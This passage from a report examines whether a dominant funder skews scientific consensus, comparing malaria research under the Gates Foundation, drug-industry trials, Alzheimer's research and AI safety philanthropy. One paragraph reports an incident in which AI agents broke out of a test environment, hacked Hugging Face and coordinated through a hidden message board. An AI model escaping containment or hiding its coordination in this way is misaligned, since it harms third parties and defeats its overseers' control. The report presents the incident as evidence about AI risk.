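Scientists can defend a shared view too hard even without a dominant donor. Since the early 1990s, most Alzheimer's researchers have thought that amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, triggers the disease. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT, a medical news site, on interviews with more than two dozen scientists who had pursued other ideas. They said that believers in amyloid had kept rivals out of leading journals, grants and conference programmes. The headline called the believers a "cabal", a word close to Kochi's "cartel".

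The US government, drug companies and several charities funded Alzheimer's research, and no single private funder was behind its focus on amyloid. The field did have a large funder, since the NIH was the largest source of money for American academics. But if most of the scientists qualified to sit on the NIH's review panels already accept the amyloid hypothesis, the panels will probably favour it even if nobody at the agency does.

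The malaria field was small, and many researchers had trained together and worked on the same trials, so they might have had trouble finding independent reviewers even if the Gates Foundation had never existed. It is impossible to tell from Kochi's memo how much of the difficulty came from the field's size and close ties and how much came from the grants.

The amyloid researchers were also at least partly right. In a large trial published in 2022, lecanemab, a drug that removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline by about a quarter over 18 months. The benefit is modest after three decades of research, and it does not show whether the rival ideas deserved more money.

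### Drug companies, where the effect is measurable

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined the findings of 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It gives the results as risk ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.27 means that an outcome was 27 percent more common in company-funded studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | If the figure were 50 in 100 for other studies |
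|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | about 64 in 100 for company-funded ones |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 67 in 100 |

The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second. They also found that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies (risk ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). Some of those studies evidently described their findings more favourably than the data justified.

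The company-funded studies did no worse on standard checks of method, and were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). Any bias must therefore enter somewhere these checks miss. Medical Xpress (2017) lists the possibilities the reviewers raised, including the choice of question, the design, selective reporting of good results and "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company can test its drug against a weak competitor in an otherwise sound trial. Companies may also mainly test drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias.

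The IPTi trials with Gates money did not report better results than the others, but there were only eight trials in all. Reliably detecting a difference between 50 and 64 percent by counting favourable results would take about 200 trials in each group. A bias as large as the drug industry's could easily go unnoticed in the malaria trials.

There is less reason to expect a foundation to favor positive results, since it gains nothing from a drug that fails. The Gates Foundation also funded competing products, so it could accept the failure of any one of them more easily than a company with a single candidate could.

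The foundation still had other reasons to want good results. Staff who have championed a treatment for years would like it to work, and a WHO recommendation makes a grant look successful. Some of the reasons were financial. Suba and Raab report that in 2006 the foundation's endowment held between $100 million and $1 billion of shares in Merck, which made an HPV vaccine that the foundation was promoting. The foundation sold the shares in 2009. They add that its global health director held substantial shares in his former employer, GlaxoSmithKline, which made a competing HPV vaccine and the malaria vaccine RTS,S. Neither fact shows that anyone altered a result, and the sums were small compared with the foundation's total wealth, but the usual assumption that a charity has no commercial interest was not strictly true.

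### Did a bigger share mean more influence?

The cases look like this side by side:

| Field | Largest funder's share | Influence on the agenda | Influence on conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria research | 32% in 2008 | Strong on eradication | Little sign in the IPTi trials |
| Demography | Unknown, several backers with one aim | Strong | Disputed |
| Oceanography | Nearly all, for decades | Strong | Some, through secrecy |
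| Cervical cancer screening | Unknown | Probable | Alleged by rivals |
| US school reform | Under 0.3% of school spending | Strong on policy | Evaluators found against the funder |
| Alzheimer's research | No dominant private funder | Alleged, by fellow scientists | Alleged, by fellow scientists |
| Drug and device trials | Often the whole cost of a trial | Strong | Measured across many trials |

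A funder's share of total spending is a poor guide to its influence. The foundation had great influence on American schools with a tiny fraction of the money, because school budgets go mostly to salaries and buildings, leaving very little for trying new ideas. Its share of the money for reform must have been far larger. Malaria research in 2008 was similar, since the foundation supplied a much larger share of the new money than of the total.

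Conclusions seem least reliable when the funder gains from a particular answer and also controls the study or its data. Drug companies often meet both conditions. The Navy controlled the data but had no reason to care whether continents move, and it delayed the right answer without producing a wrong one. In the IPTi dispute, the foundation wanted a recommendation but did not keep the trial results secret. The pattern is plausible, but these few cases only suggest it.

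### The problem of choosing cases by complaint

Most of these cases are well known because somebody complained. Kochi, Demeny, Suba and Raab, and the Alzheimer's dissenters all objected in public, and Oreskes, a historian, had already written about the influence of money on science. People write few articles about a large funder's influence in fields where it did no harm.

Selecting cases in this way can badly mislead. Suppose that 100 fields have a dominant funder and that the funder has distorted the consensus in 20 of them. If somebody complains in half of the distorted fields and in one in twenty of the others, there will be:

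- 20 × 0.5 = 10 complaints from distorted fields
- 80 × 0.05 = 4 complaints from healthy fields

A researcher who studied only the fields with complaints would find distortion in 10 of 14, or 71 percent, when the true figure is 20 percent.

The error can also go the other way. If the funder's influence is so complete that critics leave the field or stay silent, complaints will be rarer where the problem is worse. If complaints arose in 5 percent of distorted fields and 10 percent of healthy ones, only one complaint in nine would come from a distorted field. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth, so the cases can show how a funder influences a field but not how often this happens.

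An unbiased sample would have to start with funding data instead of controversies. Researchers could list every speciality above some level of funder concentration, draw some at random, and match each with a speciality of similar size and age that had many funders. G-FINDER would be a reasonable starting point, because research on several of the diseases it covers depends on one or two donors. HIV research would then be as likely to be selected as malaria research.

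Researchers would then need to measure the same thing in every field. They could collect the claims that most experts accepted in a given year and check how many held up in later, larger studies. The checkers should not know who funded each field. False consensus would also have to be common enough for its rates to be compared. If 20 percent of the fields with many funders had one, compared with 40 percent of the fields with a dominant funder, researchers would need about 80 fields of each kind to detect the difference reliably.

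Changes of funder would provide another test. When the Navy cut its spending after the Cold War, oceanographers moved towards environmental questions within a few years. Researchers could look for other fields whose main donor left for reasons unrelated to the science, such as a death, a war or a stock market crash, and see whether scientists' opinions changed as well as their topics.

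## How closely does AI safety resemble malaria research in 2008?

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, whether people misuse it or lose control of it. Outside the AI companies, the field depends on one private funder much more heavily than malaria research did in 2008, and it has fewer ways to find out that a shared belief is wrong. Some people say that fear of losing grants has discouraged some criticism, but there is no good evidence that money has changed research findings. The funding may soon change greatly, because the founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised to give away far more than AI safety has ever received.

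### Who pays for AI safety?

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In 2018 Stanford Social Innovation Review reported that Coefficient had given about $51 million in total for AI safety. At its 2026 pace, Coefficient commits that much in under three weeks.

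Manifund, a small online funding platform, keeps a list of the main private funders. The figures below come from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and many are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m (72%) | $1,000m (54%) |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m (13%) |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m (11%) | $200m (11%) |
| Macroscopic | $30m (5%) | $100m (5%) |
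| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100m (5%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m (6%) | $64m (3%) |
| All others | $32m (6%) | $138m (7%) |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

The concentration index for AI safety funding is 0.54 for 2025, which corresponds to fewer than two equal funders. It falls to 0.33 for 2026, or three equal funders, about the same as HIV research in 2008. The fairest comparison with malaria research excludes industry money. On that basis, the malaria index in 2008 was 0.22 and the Gates Foundation's share was 39 percent.

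The 2026 column probably understates how concentrated the field is. Longview has taken down the page that gave its target as $200 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has not published a list of its AI grants, and its programme also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Excluding it raises Coefficient's share to 62 percent and the index to 0.42.

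Coefficient Giving's own figures are also rough. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. About $85 million of the 2025 total came from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and leaving that out lowers Coefficient's share to 67 percent. Some of these commitments cover two or three years, so its grantees spend less in a year than the totals suggest. But in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than any other funder on the list expects to give all year.

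An adviser to wealthy donors wrote in 2026 that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder of AI safety. He disclosed that he runs an advisory firm and a small fund, so he would benefit if donors gave through more organisations. He was roughly right about 2025, when only Longview gave more than a tenth of Coefficient's total, at about a seventh. For 2026, the OpenAI Foundation should reach a quarter of Coefficient's total and Longview a fifth, if they meet their targets.

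Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, also backs some of the smaller funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its main 2026 round, Tallinn provided $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million, and Moskovitz's money accounted for nearly all of the fund's growth since 2025. Moskovitz also promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Tallinn supports too. But Coefficient also has other donors, who provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

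### Counting companies and governments

The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend on their AI institutes. There seems to be no reliable total for either. If together they spent about $1.26 billion, Coefficient's expected share for 2026 would fall to 32 percent, the same as the Gates Foundation's share of all malaria research in 2008. If three companies spent that whole amount in equal parts, the index would be 0.17, almost the same as malaria's 0.18.

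Spending on that scale is plausible. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, writes that safety researchers at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year. A thousand of them at $1 million each would cost $1 billion, not counting computers. So funding for AI safety as a whole may be no more concentrated than funding for malaria research was.

But as with drug companies, outside researchers can't apply for most of this money. The leading AI companies set up a joint fund for outside safety research in 2023 with a little over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 projects shared more than $5 million in one round. The fund now appears to be winding down.

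Company money still reduces Coefficient's power over researchers. A malaria scientist in Tanzania who fell out with the Gates Foundation had few other options, but many AI safety researchers could take a better-paid job at an AI company, so they risk less by offending Coefficient. Those who took such a job would not be independent, however, because they would work for one of the companies whose products they were studying.

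### How much do individual groups depend on Coefficient?

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had received commitments of over $30 million during 2025. It named Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. A copy of Coefficient's grant record on Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a three-year, $28.675 million grant to FAR.AI, dated September 2025. If the total was only slightly over $30 million, about 95 percent of it came from Coefficient.

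BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety, has more varied funding. Its chief executive says it has raised $71 million in total, and Coefficient's 2025 grant of $25.6 million was 36 percent of that. Coefficient's share is higher, because it gave BlueDot another grant in 2026 to take over a programme for people changing careers.

Large grantees would struggle to replace Coefficient's funding. Coefficient recently approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive people. That is about $35 million a year, more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute in 2026. A group that spends $200,000 a year has many more alternatives. BlueDot alone has made over 1,200 small grants.

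Coefficient also makes decisions quickly and with few people. It says a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it agreed to give him $10 million for a new institute. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, said a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

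Coefficient spreads its decisions across more people than the early Gates Foundation, which had three experts. By Manifund's count, 43 of Coefficient's staff work on grants in AI-focused teams. But a grantee mostly deals with one or two of them, and Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research instead of open applications. Researchers therefore have reason to care what particular grantmakers think of them, much as Attaran said malaria scientists cared what the foundation's head of malaria thought of them.

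Kochi's complaint about scarce reviewers also has a parallel in AI safety. In 2026 the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of nine outside groups for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, though the panel could not approve or block any of them. The four groups it named included FAR.AI, which receives money from both that fund and Coefficient. The organisation probably turned to grantees for some of this advice because they knew the subject.

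### Have researchers held back criticism?

In 2021 two researchers published a paper criticising the study of existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. AI safety is a large part of that subject. They wrote that they had gone through 28 drafts and lost sleep, friends and mentors over the paper. Senior scholars had told them privately that they could lose funding from organisations such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised leading figures, and some had tried to stop them from publishing.

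This is stronger testimony than anything from malaria research, because the two critics used their own names and described pressure on their own work. But they did not name the scholars or publish any messages. They said they did not know whether the fear was justified, and one of them later added that her dealings with the funder's staff suggested it was not. A writer who was about to join Open Philanthropy pointed out that it had funded one critic's institute, at Oxford, for years and had apparently given nothing since 2015 to the other's, at Cambridge. He had looked for a case of it punishing a critic and found none.

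The critics replied that junior researchers depend on senior ones, who may wrongly fear the funder's reaction. If a professor tells a student to drop a paper because he believes it will upset the funder, the criticism goes unpublished even if the funder would have welcomed it. Kochi's theory requires only that researchers believe the funder would object. A funder's tolerance therefore protects debate only if people know about it and trust it.

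The donor adviser also recalled strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He works with charities in several fields and did not say that these meetings were about AI. Organisations with a large funder normally ask this question, and it shows that the funder influences what they choose to work on, not what they conclude.

Coefficient's staff reject the idea that grantees have to share its views. One of its senior grantmakers, responding to what he saw as misconceptions about its AI funding, listed staff and grantees who had publicly criticised the leading AI companies. The list is useful evidence that Coefficient's funding does not stop people from criticising those companies, but weaker evidence that grantees feel free to criticise Coefficient itself. A long-standing critic who runs another organisation in the field agreed that Coefficient worked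 with people who disagreed with it, but thought its main donor was less tolerant.

The same grantmaker confirmed that Good Ventures had declined to fund some kinds of right-of-centre work on AI policy. He said the boundaries were vague, that Coefficient recommended such projects to other donors, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* also mentions areas that Good Ventures is not well placed to support. It estimates that the projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI grants. The estimate may be too high, since it was part of an appeal for money. But if it is roughly right, one couple's preferences were leaving some of the most valuable work short of funds.

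In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, openly cancelled a recommended grant because of a researcher's public statements, which it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Manifund's account does not describe the statements, so it is unclear whether they concerned research. A funder may reasonably refuse to support someone whose behaviour it finds offensive, but the cancellation reminded other applicants that they could lose a grant over their public comments.

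AI safety researchers nevertheless disagree strongly in public. The evaluators for Lightcone Commons include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods, everyone will die. Coefficient's senior grantmaker is less certain but also thinks disaster is probable under current conditions. Tallinn wants speed limits and off-switches for AI. Moskovitz has put money into rounds run by Lightcone Commons and by Tallinn's fund, so people who don't share all of Coefficient's views decide how some of his money is spent.

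AI safety researchers disagree mostly about how large the danger is and what to do about it. Few researchers who think the danger is imaginary would want a career in AI safety, and few funders would pay them to have one. This selection effect would exist however many funders the field had.

The effect may be stronger in AI safety because Coefficient helped create the field. The Gates Foundation entered a century-old discipline with its own journals and departments. Coefficient made its first grant to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in 2019, when it was a student side project with $250,000. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, and Berger writes that its graduates make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. A company researcher who receives no money from Coefficient today may therefore have entered the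 field through a programme it paid for. Opinion in the field is less diverse than the amount of company and government funding suggests.

Neither AI safety nor malaria research seems to have a published survey on whether grantees have withheld criticism.

### What could show that the field is wrong?

Malaria research could recover from a mistaken consensus because other people kept producing evidence. AI safety has some of the same checks, but they are weaker.

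| Check | Malaria research in 2008 | AI safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Randomised trials of drugs, nets and vaccines | Tests of existing AI systems, but not of future ones |
| Outcomes one can count | Cases and deaths, with large uncertainty | Incidents, but no catastrophe to count |
| Public research money | NIH, European Commission, UK Medical Research Council and others | Several programmes, mostly small |
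| Official referee | WHO | None with similar authority |

Researchers can test today's AI systems more cheaply than doctors can test a drug. They can repeat an experiment thousands of times in a day, and a sceptic with access to the same model can check the result. If a Coefficient grantee claimed that a widely available model lied to its users, other scientists could quickly find out whether that was true. Such findings are at least as easy to correct as the results of a malaria trial.

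AI safety's funding depends most on the belief that much more capable AI could cause a catastrophe, which nobody can test in a trial. This belief is more like the Lancet Commission's prediction that the world could eradicate malaria by 2050 than the claim that IPTi prevents malaria. In both cases, experts have to extrapolate from what they can observe. But malaria researchers can count cases each year to see whether they are on course. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far doesn't provide a similar check, because it is consistent both with the danger having been exaggerated and with it still lying ahead.

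In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, the agents coordinated through a hidden message board. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Safety researchers had warned for years that AI agents might do something like this, and the incident is some evidence that they were right. It does not show how often such incidents will happen or how much worse they could get.

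Forecasts are another check. Berger writes that for several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, and that colleagues who expected powerful AI sooner turned out to be much more accurate. Their prediction could have failed, so its success supports their view of how fast AI would improve. It does not settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, or whether the research that Coefficient funds makes it safer.

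Coefficient also helps pay for the measurements. It recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, and calls Epoch "a public source of truth on the trajectory of AI". Gates had similar hopes for IHME. The risk is smaller for AI capabilities, because companies publish their own test results and the millions of people who use the models would notice if Epoch badly overstated what AI could do.

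AI safety falls furthest short of malaria research in public funding. In 2008 the NIH gave malaria researchers a large public alternative to the Gates Foundation. The US government's AI Forge programme offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for research on understanding and controlling AI. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million for research on aligning AI with human intentions, but private funders and AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, contribute to it. By comparison, Coefficient gave $160 million to a single new organisation, Resolution, in 2026.

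AI safety also lacks a body that can reject a proposal, as WHO's expert group rejected IPTi in 2007. The nearest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments supported it, but it makes no policy recommendations. The report could conclude that a claim lacks support, and the funders and companies could carry on as before.

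### Do researchers outside the network agree?

Some prominent people worried about AI without needing a grant. Stanford Social Innovation Review mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who was rich enough to finance his own AI institute. If only people with Coefficient's money had worried, that would be a strong reason to suspect that the money was responsible.

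In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10 percent or more. Most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The great majority did not work on safety, so Coefficient's grants cannot easily explain their concern.

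The survey supports a moderate version of the field's view, but not the view that catastrophe is likely, which a minority of respondents held. Safety researchers may be more worried because they have studied the problem more closely, or because worried people choose to study it. Respondents who build AI for a living also have reasons to believe their work is safe.

The survey also has weaknesses. About 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those interested in the risks may have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts has itself received grants from Open Philanthropy. The answers are also three years old, and AI was far less capable then.

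### The case for Coefficient

In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), a Semafor interview, Berger argues that organisations such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He says that governments move too slowly to build this expertise, that their AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that one would not want companies to regulate themselves. When OpenAI needed outside investigators in July, Redwood already had people who could do the work.

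This is a good argument, and a stronger one than the Gates Foundation could make. Malaria research was underfunded in 2000, but it existed. When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, very few donors took the subject seriously. Without one big funder, the field would probably have been much smaller, rather than supported by many funders. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been involved for a long time. AI's growing fame had not yet attracted many new ones.

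Berger also says that the early bets "have aged really well". They have, in the sense that AI became important as quickly as his colleagues predicted. Berger came to Coefficient to work on global health and was sceptical about AI at first, so he did not start out wanting this to be true. But the oldest large bet is an awkward example, because it went to OpenAI, which Coefficient's grantees now investigate. OpenAI was then a small non-profit. It received about $30 million of the first $51 million, and Open Philanthropy's director joined its board.

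In his annual letter, he warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. To avoid this, he prefers to fund anything that is cost-effective enough, whether or not it fits a master plan. That leaves room for grantees' ideas, but Coefficient's staff still estimate the cost-effectiveness. With more money to spend, the organisation is also now designing projects itself and looking for people to run them, which gives it more influence over the agenda.

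### Money from AI company shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at that price. The company also set aside 5 percent of its stock for a charitable fund. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, Associated Press, 2026) reports that employees may also become rich enough to make large donations, but that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

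Anthropic's founders are not certain to give any of the money they have pledged. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. OpenAI's employees will have to wait longer to sell their shares on the stock market. In September, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that the chief executive had called this an "ill-advised moment to go public". By December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027 and had cut the valuation it wanted from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

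In May, before either listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion to give. If they gave away a tenth each year, that would be $37 billion. Much of it would go to global health, animal welfare and other causes, but even a twentieth of the $37 billion would double total private funding for AI safety.

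The effect on concentration depends on who distributes the money. Suppose Anthropic's founders gave 1 percent of their pledge, or $1.12 billion, to AI safety each year, and all other funders kept their funding at 2026 levels.

| Who distributes the extra $1.12 billion | Coefficient's share | Concentration index | Equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 71% | 0.52 | about 2 |
| One new foundation | 34% | 0.27 | nearly 4 |
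| Seven founders, separately | 34% | 0.15 | nearly 7 |

So the same gift could make AI safety either as concentrated as it was in 2025 or less concentrated than malaria research was in 2008. Semafor describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to handle much of the new money. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he has no idea how much it will receive.

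Seven founders would also be less independent of one another than the index suggests, because they have worked together for years and their fortunes depend on the same company. Grantmakers already move between the big funders. The OpenAI Foundation has hired senior staff from Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences, and the head of one AI safety fund advises Schmidt's programme. New foundations that hired from the same small group might repeat one another's mistakes.

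A bigger problem is that the researchers who examine AI companies would depend on those companies' success for their funding. If a group funded by Anthropic's founders discovered that an Anthropic model was dangerous, publishing would embarrass its donors and could reduce their wealth. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cut the founders' pledge by about $11 billion, six times what private funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. The same group might also find it easier to publish bad news about OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The Gates Foundation's shares in Merck created a similar but far smaller conflict.

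Some of this conflict already existed, because Coefficient's money comes mainly from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds AI. But Coefficient has tried to limit its financial interests. Manifund reports that when Coefficient or Good Ventures invests in an AI or biosecurity company, they normally donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys bed nets. That way, their grants for AI policy can't raise the value of their own investments. Astralis goes further and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

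Donors from Anthropic could remove much of their financial conflict of interest by selling their shares before funding anyone who studies the company. They would still have friends there and a reputation to protect. They would also give up any later rise in the share price, which would be hard for founders who believe in their company and want to give away as much as possible.

TNW also warns that budgets for checking AI companies will rise and fall with those companies' share prices, so a crash would cut the money for scrutiny just when the case for it was strongest. Whether scrutiny would be most needed then depends on the cause of the crash. If investors sold because AI had turned out to be less powerful than they hoped, safety research could shrink without much harm. But if they sold because an AI system had caused a disaster, safety researchers would lose funding when governments most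 needed their help.

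## What can protect independent judgement in a field with one large funder?

Most remedies tried so far address only part of the problem. WHO now separates the people who judge malaria research from those who conduct it more than it did in 2007, though some of the judges still have ties to the Gates Foundation. Prizes for critics cost little, but they rarely seem to change a funder's mind on big questions. Having more large funders would probably help most, as long as they hired different people and did not just copy one another.

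### Separating the judges from the researchers

During the IPTi dispute, WHO staff belonged to the consortium whose evidence WHO had to judge. An interviewee who later worked at WHO told D'Souza and Parkhurst that this was probably a mistake. The interviewee thought WHO staff should talk regularly with researchers about what evidence they need, but should not join the consortium.

In 2011 WHO used a Gates Foundation grant to redesign how it sets malaria policy. *Strengthening the policy setting process for global malaria control and elimination* (D'Souza and Newman, 2012) describes the result, the Malaria Policy Advisory Committee. The paper is an official account, since Newman ran WHO's malaria department and D'Souza worked for the committee. An independent panel chose the committee's 15 members from 100 applicants. Members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests. They try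 to reach consensus, and if they fail, the chair reports both the majority and the minority view.

Observers can attend most of the discussions, but the committee writes its recommendations in private, so a donor cannot see which member argued against a project the donor paid for. Such secrecy also usually makes a committee harder to check. WHO publishes the minutes and recommendations afterwards.

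The committee first met in early 2012, when it approved SMC. Abdulla, Alonso and colleagues (2012), in *Inaugural meeting of the malaria policy advisory committee to the WHO*, report that it also raised the minimum standard for rapid malaria tests after hearing arguments on both sides. It asked for a new group to study how to estimate malaria deaths, at almost the same time as IHME published its much higher figure. The committee wanted this group to include people from outside malaria research, a sensible precaution in a field where most experts know one another.

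Many of the people D'Souza and Parkhurst interviewed valued the new openness. One said that the IPTi process had seemed "a bit cloak and dagger", whereas everyone knew in advance who sat on the new committee and what its job was.

### Are the committee's members free of Gates money?

Fred Binka of the University of Ghana sat on a WHO panel on malaria vaccines. According to WHO's *Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE)*, he told the panel that he worked with a network that had a $17 million grant from the Gates Foundation. The network helped prepare sites for the final trial of the RTS,S vaccine, which the foundation largely funded. WHO classed this interest as financially significant but "non-specific", meaning that it did not concern the subject of the panel's work. That classification is hard to understand, since the panel advised on malaria vaccines in late-stage trials.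 WHO's test for financial significance also mentions money from vaccine companies but not from foundations.

Other founding members had judged or were about to judge work close to their own. Pedro Alonso and Marcel Tanner had co-written the report of the first IPTi trial, and Brian Greenwood had co-written the report of the first SMC trial. The committee's account of the meeting that approved SMC does not record whether Greenwood took part in the decision. ISGlobal's *MESA Steering Committee* also lists Alonso, Binka and Tanner as members of that body, which coordinated research on malaria eradication. Its other members included Newman and Regina Rabinovich, who was by then at Harvard, as well as an officer of the Gates Foundation.

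The committee is now called the Malaria Policy Advisory Group. Before its April 2025 meeting, 13 of its 16 members declared interests, WHO (2025) reports. WHO decided that none conflicted with the agenda and let all members take part in every session. One member directs regional malaria work for PATH, a major Gates grantee. The foundation's malaria director is now a standing observer, a position the foundation did not have in 2012. Observers cannot help write the recommendations.

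WHO has sometimes been stricter. In 2015 it excluded members who had been involved in the final RTS,S trial from a discussion of the results. This stops people from judging their own trials, but it does not affect a member who hopes to win a Gates grant next year.

A committee with no Gates-funded members would be hard to assemble. If a third of the qualified experts have Gates funding, a panel of 16 chosen at random has about one chance in 650 of including none of them. WHO could exclude them all, but would lose many of the people who know most about running trials. It would be more practical to reserve a few seats for people with no recent Gates funding, such as statisticians and drug-safety specialists from other fields.

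Who picks the members also matters. In 2011 the selection panel included representatives of WHO's partner organisations. WHO's *Call for experts for the Malaria Policy Advisory Group (MPAG)* now leaves the choice to WHO "in its sole discretion". This gives donors fewer ways to influence the selection but makes it easier for WHO officials to choose people who agree with them.

### WHO's rules on private foundations

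In May 2016 WHO's member governments adopted rules, still in force, for dealing with companies, charities, universities and foundations. These rules, the World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), allow a foundation to attend WHO meetings to exchange information, but "never for the formulation of advice". Giving money does not entitle a foundation to a say in how WHO runs its programmes, and WHO lists the contributions publicly. Global Policy Forum's *FENSA* calls this the first comprehensive framework of its kind in the United Nations system, and notes that observers disagree about whether it is strong enough.

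WHO's rules are looser for foundations than for companies. WHO does not accept staff on loan from companies, or company money for setting health standards. It may accept both from foundations, though governments asked for limits on loaned staff, including a maximum stay of two years.

The IPTi dispute shows why this difference matters. The framework counts gathering and preparing evidence as part of setting policy, so it would cover an office like the one the Gates Foundation paid for inside WHO. WHO would now have to assess the risk of undue influence before accepting a grant for such an office, but could still accept the money.

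Under the framework, WHO's programmes should also "strive" not to depend on one source of money. It sets no maximum share and no penalty, and the foundation was still paying for more than half of WHO's polio work in 2022 and 2023. The framework's other main limitation is that it regulates institutions, while a professor with a large Gates grant comes under separate rules for individual experts. It therefore does little about the linked grantees who worried Kochi.

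Rules on conflicts of interest also need people to apply them. *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO’s Consultative Processes* found that WHO had not checked outside organisations adequately when it consulted on alcohol policy. Drinks companies have an obvious interest in weak alcohol policies. WHO staff would probably find it harder to spot a conflict of interest in a foundation that shares their goal of ending malaria.

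### When the funder pays for a review

A funder can pay an outside body to check the evidence. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers might have said no. Suppose that a health minister thinks a treatment has a 50 percent chance of being worth using, and that a reviewer approves 90 percent of good treatments. The minister's confidence after an approval depends on how often the reviewer also approves bad ones:

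- 20 percent of bad treatments approved: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 82 percent
- 80 percent of bad treatments approved: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 53 percent

A reviewer that wants more work from the funder may be closer to the second case, and the minister can then learn very little from its approval.

The Institute of Medicine was willing to question the consortium's work on IPTi, but its review looked like an attempt to bypass WHO because WHO's own experts had not finished their review. The foundation's evaluation of its American teacher project did not have this problem, because no official body was about to rule on the same question.

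The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Boston, protects its independence better by getting its core funding in roughly equal parts from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, which often want opposite answers. In the 1990s Harvard researchers linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and industry groups objected to regulation based on data they could not examine. The institute gave the data to a separate team, which reported in 2000 that the main findings held up. Car makers could not easily dismiss a review they had helped pay for. But the reanalysis took years, and a delay that long could keep children from getting a treatment that might save their lives.

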